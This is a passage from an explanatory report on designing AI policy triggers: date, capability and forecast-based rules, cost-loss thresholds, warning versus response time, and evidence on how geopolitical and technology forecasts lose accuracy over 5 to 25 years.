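# Designing AI policy triggers when forecasts weaken with distance

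## Forecast horizon, scoring and types of policy trigger

A policy trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies which event, measurement, forecast or date will prompt a policy response. Flood agencies and central banks have used such rules for years, and AI companies and legislatures now write them too. For example, a company might promise stronger security once its models reach a certain level of ability, or a parliament might set the date when developers' duties begin. Because the people who write a trigger are deciding now how to respond to later conditions, every trigger depends on some view of the future, even if it is unstated.

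The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Accuracy tends to fall as the horizon grows, at rates that differ considerably between geopolitics, technology and economics. Trigger designers therefore need a way to measure how informative a forecast still is at the horizon where policymakers have to commit. Most of the tools for this come from meteorology, where forecasters issue probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained.

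### Scoring a forecast

The simplest forecast is the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens in a comparable set of cases. If it rained on three of the last ten days, the base rate of rain is 30%. Meteorologists call this figure climatology. It requires no specific insight into tomorrow, so it is a natural benchmark for forecasters who claim to have that insight.

To compare forecasters, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that now carries his name. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all forecasts. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. (Brier's original version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every figure;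 the numbers below use the modern scale.)

Brier's own example had ten forecasts and three rainy days. The forecaster, who varied the probability from case to case, scored 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, the average of 0.49 for each of the three rainy days and 0.09 for each of the seven dry ones. Forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

Those scores reflect both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events rated at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. The person who kept saying 20% was off by ten percentage points, and squaring 0.1 gives the extra 0.01 in their score. Resolution is how well forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it does not. Both people who repeated one number had no resolution, while the real forecaster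 had enough to cut the score by more than half.

The Brier score splits cleanly along these lines. In the form given by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, it reads:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events, not on the forecasts.

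Calibration is easier to achieve than resolution. Zhu and Ebert point out that statisticians can always correct calibration afterwards by relabelling the probabilities to fit the record, but relabelling cannot add resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they need not contain any information. For example, a forecaster who always repeats the correct base rate has perfect calibration and zero resolution. A long-range forecast praised as "well-calibrated" may therefore contain very little information. Correcting calibration also has a practical limit at long horizons, because it needs a record of outcomes, which ten-year forecasts take ten years to supply.

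The choice of benchmark also matters when a quantity is trending. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, a period of warming. On the score he used for temperatures, their resolution was 0.079 kelvin against the long-run average, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast that started from the previous summer's temperature. Knowing the previous summer's temperature was therefore enough to get close to half of the apparent skill. AI capabilities trend far more steeply, so a forecaster can beat an old base rate just by extending the trend line.

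### Date, state and forecast triggers

A date trigger fires on a fixed calendar date. For example, the European Union's AI Act will apply its rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Dates need no measurement and everyone can plan around them, but setting one involves an implicit forecast of what will be ready and what will be dangerous by then. The EU's original date for the high-risk obligations was 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses were concerned about it because there were too few standards and technical guidelines.

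A state trigger fires when something observed crosses a threshold, whenever that happens. The best-known form in AI is the if-then commitment, which requires safeguards Y to be in place if a model has capability X. Holden Karnofsky describes these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Under the commitment, a developer could deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to extract such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

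Attaching the threshold to capability lets people who disagree about timing sign the same commitment. Someone who thinks the capability will never arrive can sign alongside someone who expects it next year, because the first person believes the commitment will require little beyond testing. Capability is also a more practical basis for a threshold, since *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. However, Karnofsky himself warns that a model may look harmless in testing and show the capability later, when someone prompts it differently or gives it more tools.

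A forecast trigger fires when the predicted probability of an event passes a set level. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes one for AI. Independent forecasting models, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory, would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low. Abaluck argues that the capabilities measured under if-then commitments may be poor proxies for danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody was measuring. He leaves the exact threshold for later work, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call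 for immediate action.

A state trigger and a forecast trigger can prompt the same response. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster at the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, a funder might commit to release $100 million once an AI-enabled cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion in damage, which is a state trigger. With a forecast trigger, the funder would instead release the money once a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%, possibly long before the attack.

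Three further provisions control how long a rule lasts or when it must begin:

- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A duty to report large AI training runs might lapse after five years in this way.
- A review clause requires officials to re-examine a rule at set times, without ending it. A regulator might have to reconsider every two years how much computing power brings a model under a law.
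- A backstop date brings a rule into effect even if its condition has not been met. Safeguards might become compulsory when technical standards are ready, or on 1 January 2029 at the latest.

Review clauses are particularly useful in a field where measurements go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommends mechanisms for updating threshold values and for replacing the metric.

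### The cost-loss rule

How high should a probability be before somebody acts on it? Weather economics has a standard answer, with roots going back at least to 1922. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets it out for users of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss L if it does. With probability p of the event, not acting costs pL on average. Acting is cheaper whenever C is less than pL, which gives the rule:

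Act when p > C/L

The right threshold therefore depends on the user's costs as well as the weather. Richardson lists real ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its trucks at a 13% chance of ice, even though most of those nights will be ice-free. In AI policy, C might be the cost of delaying a release and L the damage that the delay would avert.

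With C = 10 and L = 100, the rule calls for action when the forecast probability is above 10%. Suppose the base rate is 5%, and a well-calibrated short-range forecaster gives a fifth of cases a probability of 21% and the rest 1%, which averages to 5%. A long-range forecaster of the same events can only give 5% for every case.

| Policy | What happens | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | A 5% chance of losing 100 | 5 |
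| Always act | A payment of 10 every time | 10 |
| Follow the short-range forecast | A payment of 10 in a fifth of cases, a 1% chance of losing 100 in the rest | 2.8 |
| Follow the long-range forecast | 5% never exceeds 10%, so no action | 5 |
| Perfect foresight | A payment of 10 in the 5% of cases that need it | 0.5 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the short-range forecaster flags 200, of which 42 turn into the event and 158 are false alarms. It misses eight events. Acting on these flags still achieves 49% of the saving that perfect foresight would bring over never acting, though a newspaper could use the false alarms and misses to make the trigger look very bad. The Brier scores, 0.041 for the short-range forecaster and 0.048 for the long-range one, give little indication of this saving. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, explains that the Brier score does not account for the decision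 rule that someone will apply to the probabilities.

The long-range forecaster is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing, because the policymaker already knew the 5% she gives for every case. Whenever forecasts have no resolution, every case gets the same probability, so a forecast trigger fires either always or never. Which it does depends on the base rate and the costs, so the policymaker could work it out without a forecaster. At L = 100 the trigger never fires. At L = 500 the threshold drops to 2% and the trigger always fires, which is the right policy because acting every time costs 10 and never acting costs 25. Poor calibration makes things worse. If the long-range forecaster had said 15% for every case with the loss at 100, the trigger would have fired every time and doubled the cost from 5 to 10.

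A trigger can stop firing before the forecasts' resolution reaches zero. A medium-range forecaster might rate a fifth of cases at 9% and the rest at 4%. She separates riskier cases from safer ones but never crosses the 10% line, so anyone following her with that trigger pays the same 5 as someone who never acts. A user whose action cost only 5 would act above 5% and pay 4.2. Richardson shows in real data that the benefit of a forecast depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. Yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6.

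Weather forecasts also become less useful as the horizon lengthens. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) compared a single-valued AI forecast with a version that produces a spread of possible outcomes. It scored both on a scale where 0 is no better than the base rate and 1 is perfect. For unusually high or low values of variables such as temperature and wind, the single-valued forecast's best score had fallen to 0.07 by day ten, while the version with a spread still scored 0.32. Probabilities that reflect the real uncertainty remain useful for longer than a single best guess, although their value also declines.

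The rule is harder to apply to AI than to road gritting. Gritters know how often roads freeze, but there is no agreed set of comparable cases for a catastrophe that has never occurred, and hence no agreed base rate to use when forecasts stop being informative. Abaluck's partial remedy is to test forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates and lesser security incidents. These tests give some evidence of forecasters' skill but less about the catastrophe itself. Policymakers need to know only whether the base rate is above or below C/L, and if the loss is very large, even a low estimate may settle that. As Richardson notes, the simple model also assumes that people can express the consequences in numbers and care only about average cost over many cases. A government facing a loss it could suffer only once may reasonably act at a lower probability than C/L.

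### Warning time and response time

So far the arithmetic has assumed that action begun on a warning is finished before the harm arrives. Response time is how long the response takes to put in place once the trigger fires. Warning time is the time between the trigger firing and the harm that the response should prevent. For any trigger to work:

Warning time ≥ response time

If a company needs nine months to secure its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) against theft, and its tests detect a dangerous capability six months before thieves could exploit it, the protection comes three months late. A more accurate test result would not help.

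Under this condition, a forecast trigger needs forecasts that still have resolution at a horizon at least as long as the response time. Suppose the short-range forecaster above can produce her 21% and 1% ratings only one month ahead, and the protective action takes six months. Then the saving from 5 to 2.8 cannot be achieved, because the only forecast available in time is 5% for everything. Abaluck's longest horizon is twelve months, which may be long enough to order a pause but much too short to train a corps of inspectors.

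State triggers avoid the need to predict when a threshold will be crossed, but they still require a forecast, usually over a shorter period, of how quickly harm could follow. Karnofsky offers two ways to gain time. One is a "buffer", which means triggering the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The width of this safety margin, between the level at which the trigger fires and the level that is dangerous, depends on the speed of progress and how long the response takes. The other is delay. The commitment in the Carnegie Endowment paper includes holding back deployment, and development if necessary, until the safeguards are ready. Delay lengthens the warning time by postponing the hazard, but a developer can delay only its own models, and a rival's may still arrive on schedule.

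With a date trigger, companies can start preparing early because they know the date years ahead, but the harm may occur before then.

Where foresight is short, the remaining option is to respond faster, since a team that can act within a week needs only a week's warning. The Sentinel forecaster's essay puts the useful limit of geopolitical forecasting at perhaps a few years, and probably much less for AI. It recommends investing in rapid response alongside mitigation, including the ability to handle unprecedented emergencies.

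## Geopolitical forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Few people have made numerical forecasts over decades and then checked them. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) and found it hard to learn much from. Forecasters had often worded their claims vaguely, given no probabilities, or left no simple baseline to compare them with.

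The most useful material came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Expert Political Judgment project collected forecasts from specialists in the late twentieth century, mostly over one to five years. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", although Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than that phrase had led him to expect. As a sideline, Tetlock also asked small groups some 10-year and 25-year questions in 1988 and 1997. The outcomes were known by 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

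### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each time, they rated how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back this with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also rated 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as proliferation experts, based on their own accounts of their careers and publications. Nine counted as experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

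Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They are slow-changing variables whose causes scholars have studied, and they change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. That makes them easier to forecast than who will be the American president in 25 years, but harder than whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. Tetlock and colleagues compare the forecaster to a structural engineer, who cannot say on what day a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how quickly the risk grows with the slope and the soil.

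India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. India was on one list and the other two were on both, so the three countries accounted for five positive outcomes among 42 questions at 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%. Both rates depend on which countries were listed, since adding Fiji and Norway would have lowered them.

The forecasters had three baselines to beat. The first answers 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The second answers zero every time, which amounts to predicting no change. The third, and the hardest to beat, always gives the true base rate for each horizon, which nobody could have known in 1997.

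| Subject and horizon | Base rate | Score for repeating the base rate | Non-experts' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

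Across all horizons, proliferation experts had a mean Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-experts. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Each extra year of horizon added about 0.002 to the error on proliferation and 0.005 to the error on borders.

Part of that growth occurs because the questions become more uncertain over longer periods. More borders change in 25 years than in five, so even the base-rate forecast scores worse. Comparing the forecasters with that baseline is therefore a fairer way to judge their foresight. On borders, their error was a third below the baseline at five years, about a third below at ten, and only about an eighth below at 25. The proliferation experts' error at 25 years was still half the baseline.

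The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the base rate, shows the same pattern. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to three commentators, reports that the proliferation experts' AUC fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

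### Low scores on rare events

Low scores are easy to get when events are rare, so a score of 0.034 is less impressive than it looks next to the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Someone who knew nothing about any country would have scored 0.08 by answering 0% to every weapons question.

Resolution is more revealing. On weapons, the experts' resolution was 0.046 out of a total uncertainty of 0.078, so their forecasts accounted for 59% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 30% for the non-experts. Both groups had a calibration error of 0.003 or less, so nearly all of the experts' advantage came from telling the dangerous countries from the safe ones. On borders, the shares were 26% for experts and 30% for non-experts. The non-experts were therefore about as good at sorting border disputes as nuclear suspects, and their Brier score was much better on weapons because nuclear tests are rare.

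The same problem affects simple counts of right and wrong. If forecasts above 50% count as yes and those below count as no, proliferation experts were right 96% of the time and border experts 90%, but always answering no would have been right about 92% and 85% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of yes forecasts that turned out wrong. On proliferation, it was 23% for experts (15 of 66) and 45% for non-experts (37 of 83). On borders, it was 24% for experts and 27% for non-experts.

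That rate leaves out the events that forecasters missed, which matter more for designing a warning. Their counts show that proliferation experts predicted 74% of the cases where a candidate went nuclear, and non-experts predicted 41%. Border experts predicted only 37% of the border changes that occurred. Although the border experts were right 90% of the time, a government that waited for them to call a change more likely than not would have missed nearly two-thirds of the changes.

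A lower threshold catches more events. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues consider a decision-maker who acts whenever a proliferation expert's five-year forecast reaches 30%. This trigger would have caught 82% of the events and fired on only 4% of the non-events. These figures are less reliable than they look, because only one event, Pakistan's 1998 tests, fell inside a five-year window. The 82% means that nine of the eleven experts who rated Pakistan in 1997 gave a forecast of at least 30%. The trigger also fired on about eleven of the 281 non-events, so more than half of the alarms were false. By the cost-loss rule, it would still beat never acting if the action cost less than about 45% of the loss it prevented.

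### Averages and cumulative risk

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy in both subjects, especially at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues compared a simple average with a more elaborate method that tries to combine the information different forecasters hold. The elaborate method did best at 5 and 10 years, and the simple average was slightly better at 25. They argue that specialists still have distinct knowledge to contribute over a decade, whereas disagreement at 25 years is mostly noise, which averaging cancels. On borders, averaging the non-experts worked slightly better than averaging the experts. A government may therefore gain more on long-range questions from adding people to a panel than from searching for the best individual.

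Long horizons also test whether people can add up risk. If an event has probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% yearly risk therefore becomes 63% over a century, and a 10% risk over five years becomes 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures by less than the formula requires, though the proliferation experts came closest to it. If someone gives 10% for five years but only 20% for 25, trigger rules based on the two forecasts could lead to opposite decisions about the same danger.

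### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues frame their results as a contest between two schools of thought. Radical sceptics hold that small disturbances can change the course of history, so long-range forecasting is futile and any apparent success is luck. Moderate meliorists accept that predictability tends to fall as forecasts look further ahead, but they expect the rate to vary by subject, leaving some areas where skilled people can still make good long-range forecasts.

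The evidence gives the meliorists little more than an existence proof. The samples were tiny, and three countries account for every nuclear event that forecasters predicted or missed. The statistical test behind the experts' lead used 126 combinations of country and horizon, but many of these overlap. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, for example, count five times. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country. They had to give probabilities in steps of 0.1, rounding to zero anything closer to zero than to 0.1, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it hides the difference between a 3% risk and a 0.1% risk. Where a disaster would be very harmful, the threshold for acting may lie between those two figures.

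Sceptics also object that the questions were favourable. Tetlock and colleagues concede this, describing them as "easy questions in a placid period of history", but respond that the experts kept their lead when the comparison covered only the hard cases. A comparison limited to the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons proves little, because whoever gave higher probabilities would win. Adding Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which did not acquire them, makes the test fairer, and the experts still led.

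Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, attributes the fact that expertise helped in forecasting weapons development but not border changes to what he calls causal regularity. Building a bomb requires certain materials, technology and political motives, and a specialist can check for each, whereas borders move for many unrelated reasons. In Treisman's view, expertise helps in a middle range, where the causes are regular enough to learn but too obscure for an informed newspaper reader to know. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, likewise argues that people outside the field overestimate how easy it is to develop a weapon.

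According to the reply, Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggests that generalists were following a popular theory that states unable to rely on their protectors will eventually arm themselves. The average 25-year forecasts fit her suggestion fairly well. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia 14% and Japan 10%, while experts gave them 6% and 5%. For Pakistan, which did test nuclear weapons, generalists said 51% and experts 71%. Both groups were too worried about Iran, which generalists put at 46% and experts at 52%.

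Poast's larger complaint is that a bare yes-or-no probability is the wrong kind of forecast. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war and instability, explicitly assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so the absence of a great-power war in Europe does not refute him. Tetlock and colleagues agree that policymakers would learn more from forecasts of how a risk would change under different policies. Such forecasts are harder to score because only one of the policies is adopted.

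In the same data, proliferation experts in 1997 put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while non-experts said 13%. No such use occurred, so the experts scored better. If it had, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, where lower is better. A single event would have reversed the ranking, and twenty-five years without one cannot show whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it more heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an event that then happens. For such an event, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6 and a forecast of 10% scores 2.3, whereas the Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81.

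Changing how forecasts are scored does not show how large a disaster would be, which the statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues see as the main question about extreme risks. They accused Tetlock's programme of pretending to measure such risks through sports-like tournaments. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) rejected that description and argued that people can both improve probabilities and raise awareness of systemic risk. In the cost-loss rule, tournaments can help estimate the probability *p*, but policymakers need another way to estimate the loss *L*.

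### Horizons of days to a few years

Shorter-range data are far more plentiful. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project recruited many volunteers to forecast world events, mostly one to six months ahead, for IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. A chart reproduced by Muehlhauser shows their accuracy by horizon. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. The "superforecasters", whom the project selected for their record, did substantially better than chance at that range and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. How far ahead a forecast stays useful therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the subject.

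Records from public forecasting websites are easy to misread when measuring how accuracy declines with distance. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (2020), the blogger niplav analysed over 40,000 forecasts from each of two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so distance appeared to make almost no difference. When niplav compared whole questions, those that stayed open longer received slightly more accurate forecasts. The decline appeared only when niplav followed the same question over time, where forecasts generally became more accurate as the question neared resolution.

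The comparisons disagree because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and the distant future. A website might ask whether a stable country will build a nuclear weapon within ten years, which has a base rate of 2%, and who will win a close election next month. A forecaster with no special insight into either would get a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.02 on the ten-year question and 0.25 on the one-month question. Pooling her scores would suggest that she forecasts better over ten years than over one month.

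Following a single question also has a flaw if the question asks whether something will happen by a fixed date, because scores can improve as the deadline nears even if the forecaster learns nothing about the subject. Suppose a coup has a 10% chance of occurring this year, spread evenly over the months. In January, a forecaster who knows only this says 10%, for an average score of 0.09. In December, if there has been no coup, she says about 1%, and her average score is about 0.01. Her score improves only because less time remains for a coup to occur.

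Niplav also tried to estimate the distance at which forecasts become no better than guessing. The estimates ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the data, the comparison and the fitted curve, which is too wide a range for policymakers to use. The websites also have little data on long horizons yet. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted only eight questions with a scorable Metaculus forecast from five years before the answer was known.

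Prediction markets now offer much larger samples, though mostly over short periods. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied with subject and horizon. Prices more than a month from the outcome tended to be too close to 50%, and political prices were too close at nearly every horizon. On Kalshi, a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponded to a probability of about 83%. By the same calculation, a price of 10 cents corresponded to about 2%. A forecast trigger that used political prices directly as probabilities would therefore fire too late with a threshold of 80% and too often with a threshold of 10%. Adjusting the prices to match past outcomes would correct this.

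Missed events are harder to correct. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, such as military strikes. One day before the first public report, Polymarket had priced only 56% of them at 50 cents or more. It had correctly priced all 51 central-bank decisions in a comparison group, but traders knew the dates of those decisions in advance. Polymarket had advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month ahead. Because 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve as no, that figure makes its forecasts look better than they are, much as the 90% did for the border experts.

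Fan and colleagues then separated information about whether an event would happen from information about when, using the fact that Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by the end of that month cost 20 cents, while one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely, but not so soon. Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

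### Consequences for triggers

How quickly forecasts decay depends on the question, so no single cut-off year separates usable forecasts from useless ones. Ignoring everything beyond five years would have discarded the proliferation experts' 25-year forecasts, which separated events from non-events better than the five-year border forecasts did. If policymakers had instead trusted every forecast within a year, they would have accepted those of the Good Judgment Project's ordinary participants, who were close to guessing at that distance. The relevant evidence for a forecast trigger is the record of resolution on similar questions, which an overall accuracy figure or a low Brier score cannot replace.

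Long-range forecasts can also be good enough for one kind of decision and useless for another. In 1997 the experts could have advised a government to watch Pakistan and North Korea more closely than Taiwan, and that advice would have been sound for decades. But the government could not have used their answers to decide which year to have sanctions ready. When forecasters know more about whether an event will happen than about when, it makes sense to prepare early and act when a state trigger fires, provided that it fires early enough. A date trigger relies on the forecast's timing, which is usually its weakest part.

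For a new subject such as AI, it is hard to know in advance which questions resemble nuclear proliferation and which resemble borders. As a starting point, Treisman suggests that a question is more promising if the event requires identifiable steps that specialists can observe, as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. But he proposed this test after the results were known, and Tetlock and colleagues want a new tournament, running from 2024 to 2049, to find out whether the pattern holds.

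## Technology forecasts and how their errors grow

Researchers have studied the accuracy of technology forecasts in two ways. Some have tried to compare predictions that experts and institutions published decades ago with what happened. Others have used historical data to test how well past cost trends predict later costs. The cost-trend tests give much cleaner evidence, because every forecast is a number and the method stays the same, but they cover a narrower set of questions.

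### Marking old predictions

Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives examples of old predictions that are hard to score because their wording is vague. In a 1964 report for RAND, Gordon and Helmer forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. This could describe the early internet, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. Researchers who tried to check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 found only two sources, neither with a figure for 2000 itself.

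The exercises also gave forecasters little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies later checked the answers. Few studies were designed to show why one method did better than another, so a difference in their results might come from the questions, the period or the forecasters.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All of the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, and nearly all were precise enough to assess. Mullins and her colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology could establish what had happened for 435 of them. They usually counted a forecast as correct if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year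 forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine.

| Forecast horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Hit rate by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

The hit rate hardly changes with distance, but hits by chance become more likely because the window for a correct forecast widens. To model chance, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, so a random date would succeed 7 times in 59, or 12% of the time. A thirty-year forecast has a nineteen-year window, so a random date would succeed 32% of the time. Forecasters looking ten years ahead therefore did almost three times as well as chance, while those looking beyond twenty may have done little better than chance.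 Mullins's main tests hide this decline by using a single chance rate of 21%, and she concludes that no time frame was more accurate than another.

Muehlhauser does not find this model of chance convincing, and it is crude. Many of the forecasts were about population, and extending the trend would probably have been much more accurate than picking a random date.

Accuracy varied more by method than by horizon. Forecasts from quantitative trend analysis were right 48% of the time, and those from expert judgement 16%. However, all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report, so the low figure may reflect that report as much as expert judgement in general. Mullins's test could only show that a method was clearly worse than guessing, so it doesn't support her claim that every method beat an uninformed guess. After she removed outliers, expert forecasts were right 17%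 of the time, against 21% for chance. They still passed her test because the gap was small enough to be bad luck.

In an earlier study from the same research programme, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) included shorter horizons and found that accuracy did fall with distance. They also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's long-range sample does not support the conclusion about experts. Only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true, whether or not on the predicted date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends.

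### "The Year 2000"

One of Mullins's documents was *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute that became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight rate these forecasts and found that fewer than half were good and timely. The panel gave some of its best ratings to satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

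Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% came true and argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He cites the book's second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range implies a probability of at most 83%, or odds of five to one, so they must have rated the first hundred higher than that. Muehlhauser concedes that the book is ambiguous about how far it was trying to predict anything. No one polled other experts in 1967, so it is also hard to say how obvious satellite television looked at the time.

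The average combines fields with very different accuracy. Albright reports that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct. One plausible reason is that the cost of computing fell steadily for decades, so forecasters could predict cheap computers just by assuming that the trend would continue.

Forecasters are still overconfident when they are nearly certain. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) scored 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had made about their grants, mostly less than three years ahead. Staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, but the events they rated above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, though the exact figure means little because there were just eight such predictions. Their average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always answering 50%, and it showed no clear relationship with horizon. Prieto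 suspects that staff avoid long-range questions that look hopeless to predict, the same selection effect that distorts the record of public forecasting websites.

The most favourable result comes from *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, which reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts that several writers made during the 1990s about which military technologies would appear by 2020. Experts rated how accurate each statement proved, so the figure cannot be compared with Mullins's hit rates, which depend on dates. Muehlhauser counts the study among those with many of the weaknesses he describes. One of its authors explained in the defence publication War on the Rocks that major American weapons programmes commonly take about two decades to go from concept to first operation, after ten or more years of basic science. Planners therefore have to use long-range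 forecasts even if they are poor.

### Testing trends on past data

Researchers can rerun a trend forecast from any past year for which they have data, but they can't go back and ask a 1964 panel different questions. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) reran such forecasts for technology costs. They assembled 66 cost series, ranging from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene, beer and milk, and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

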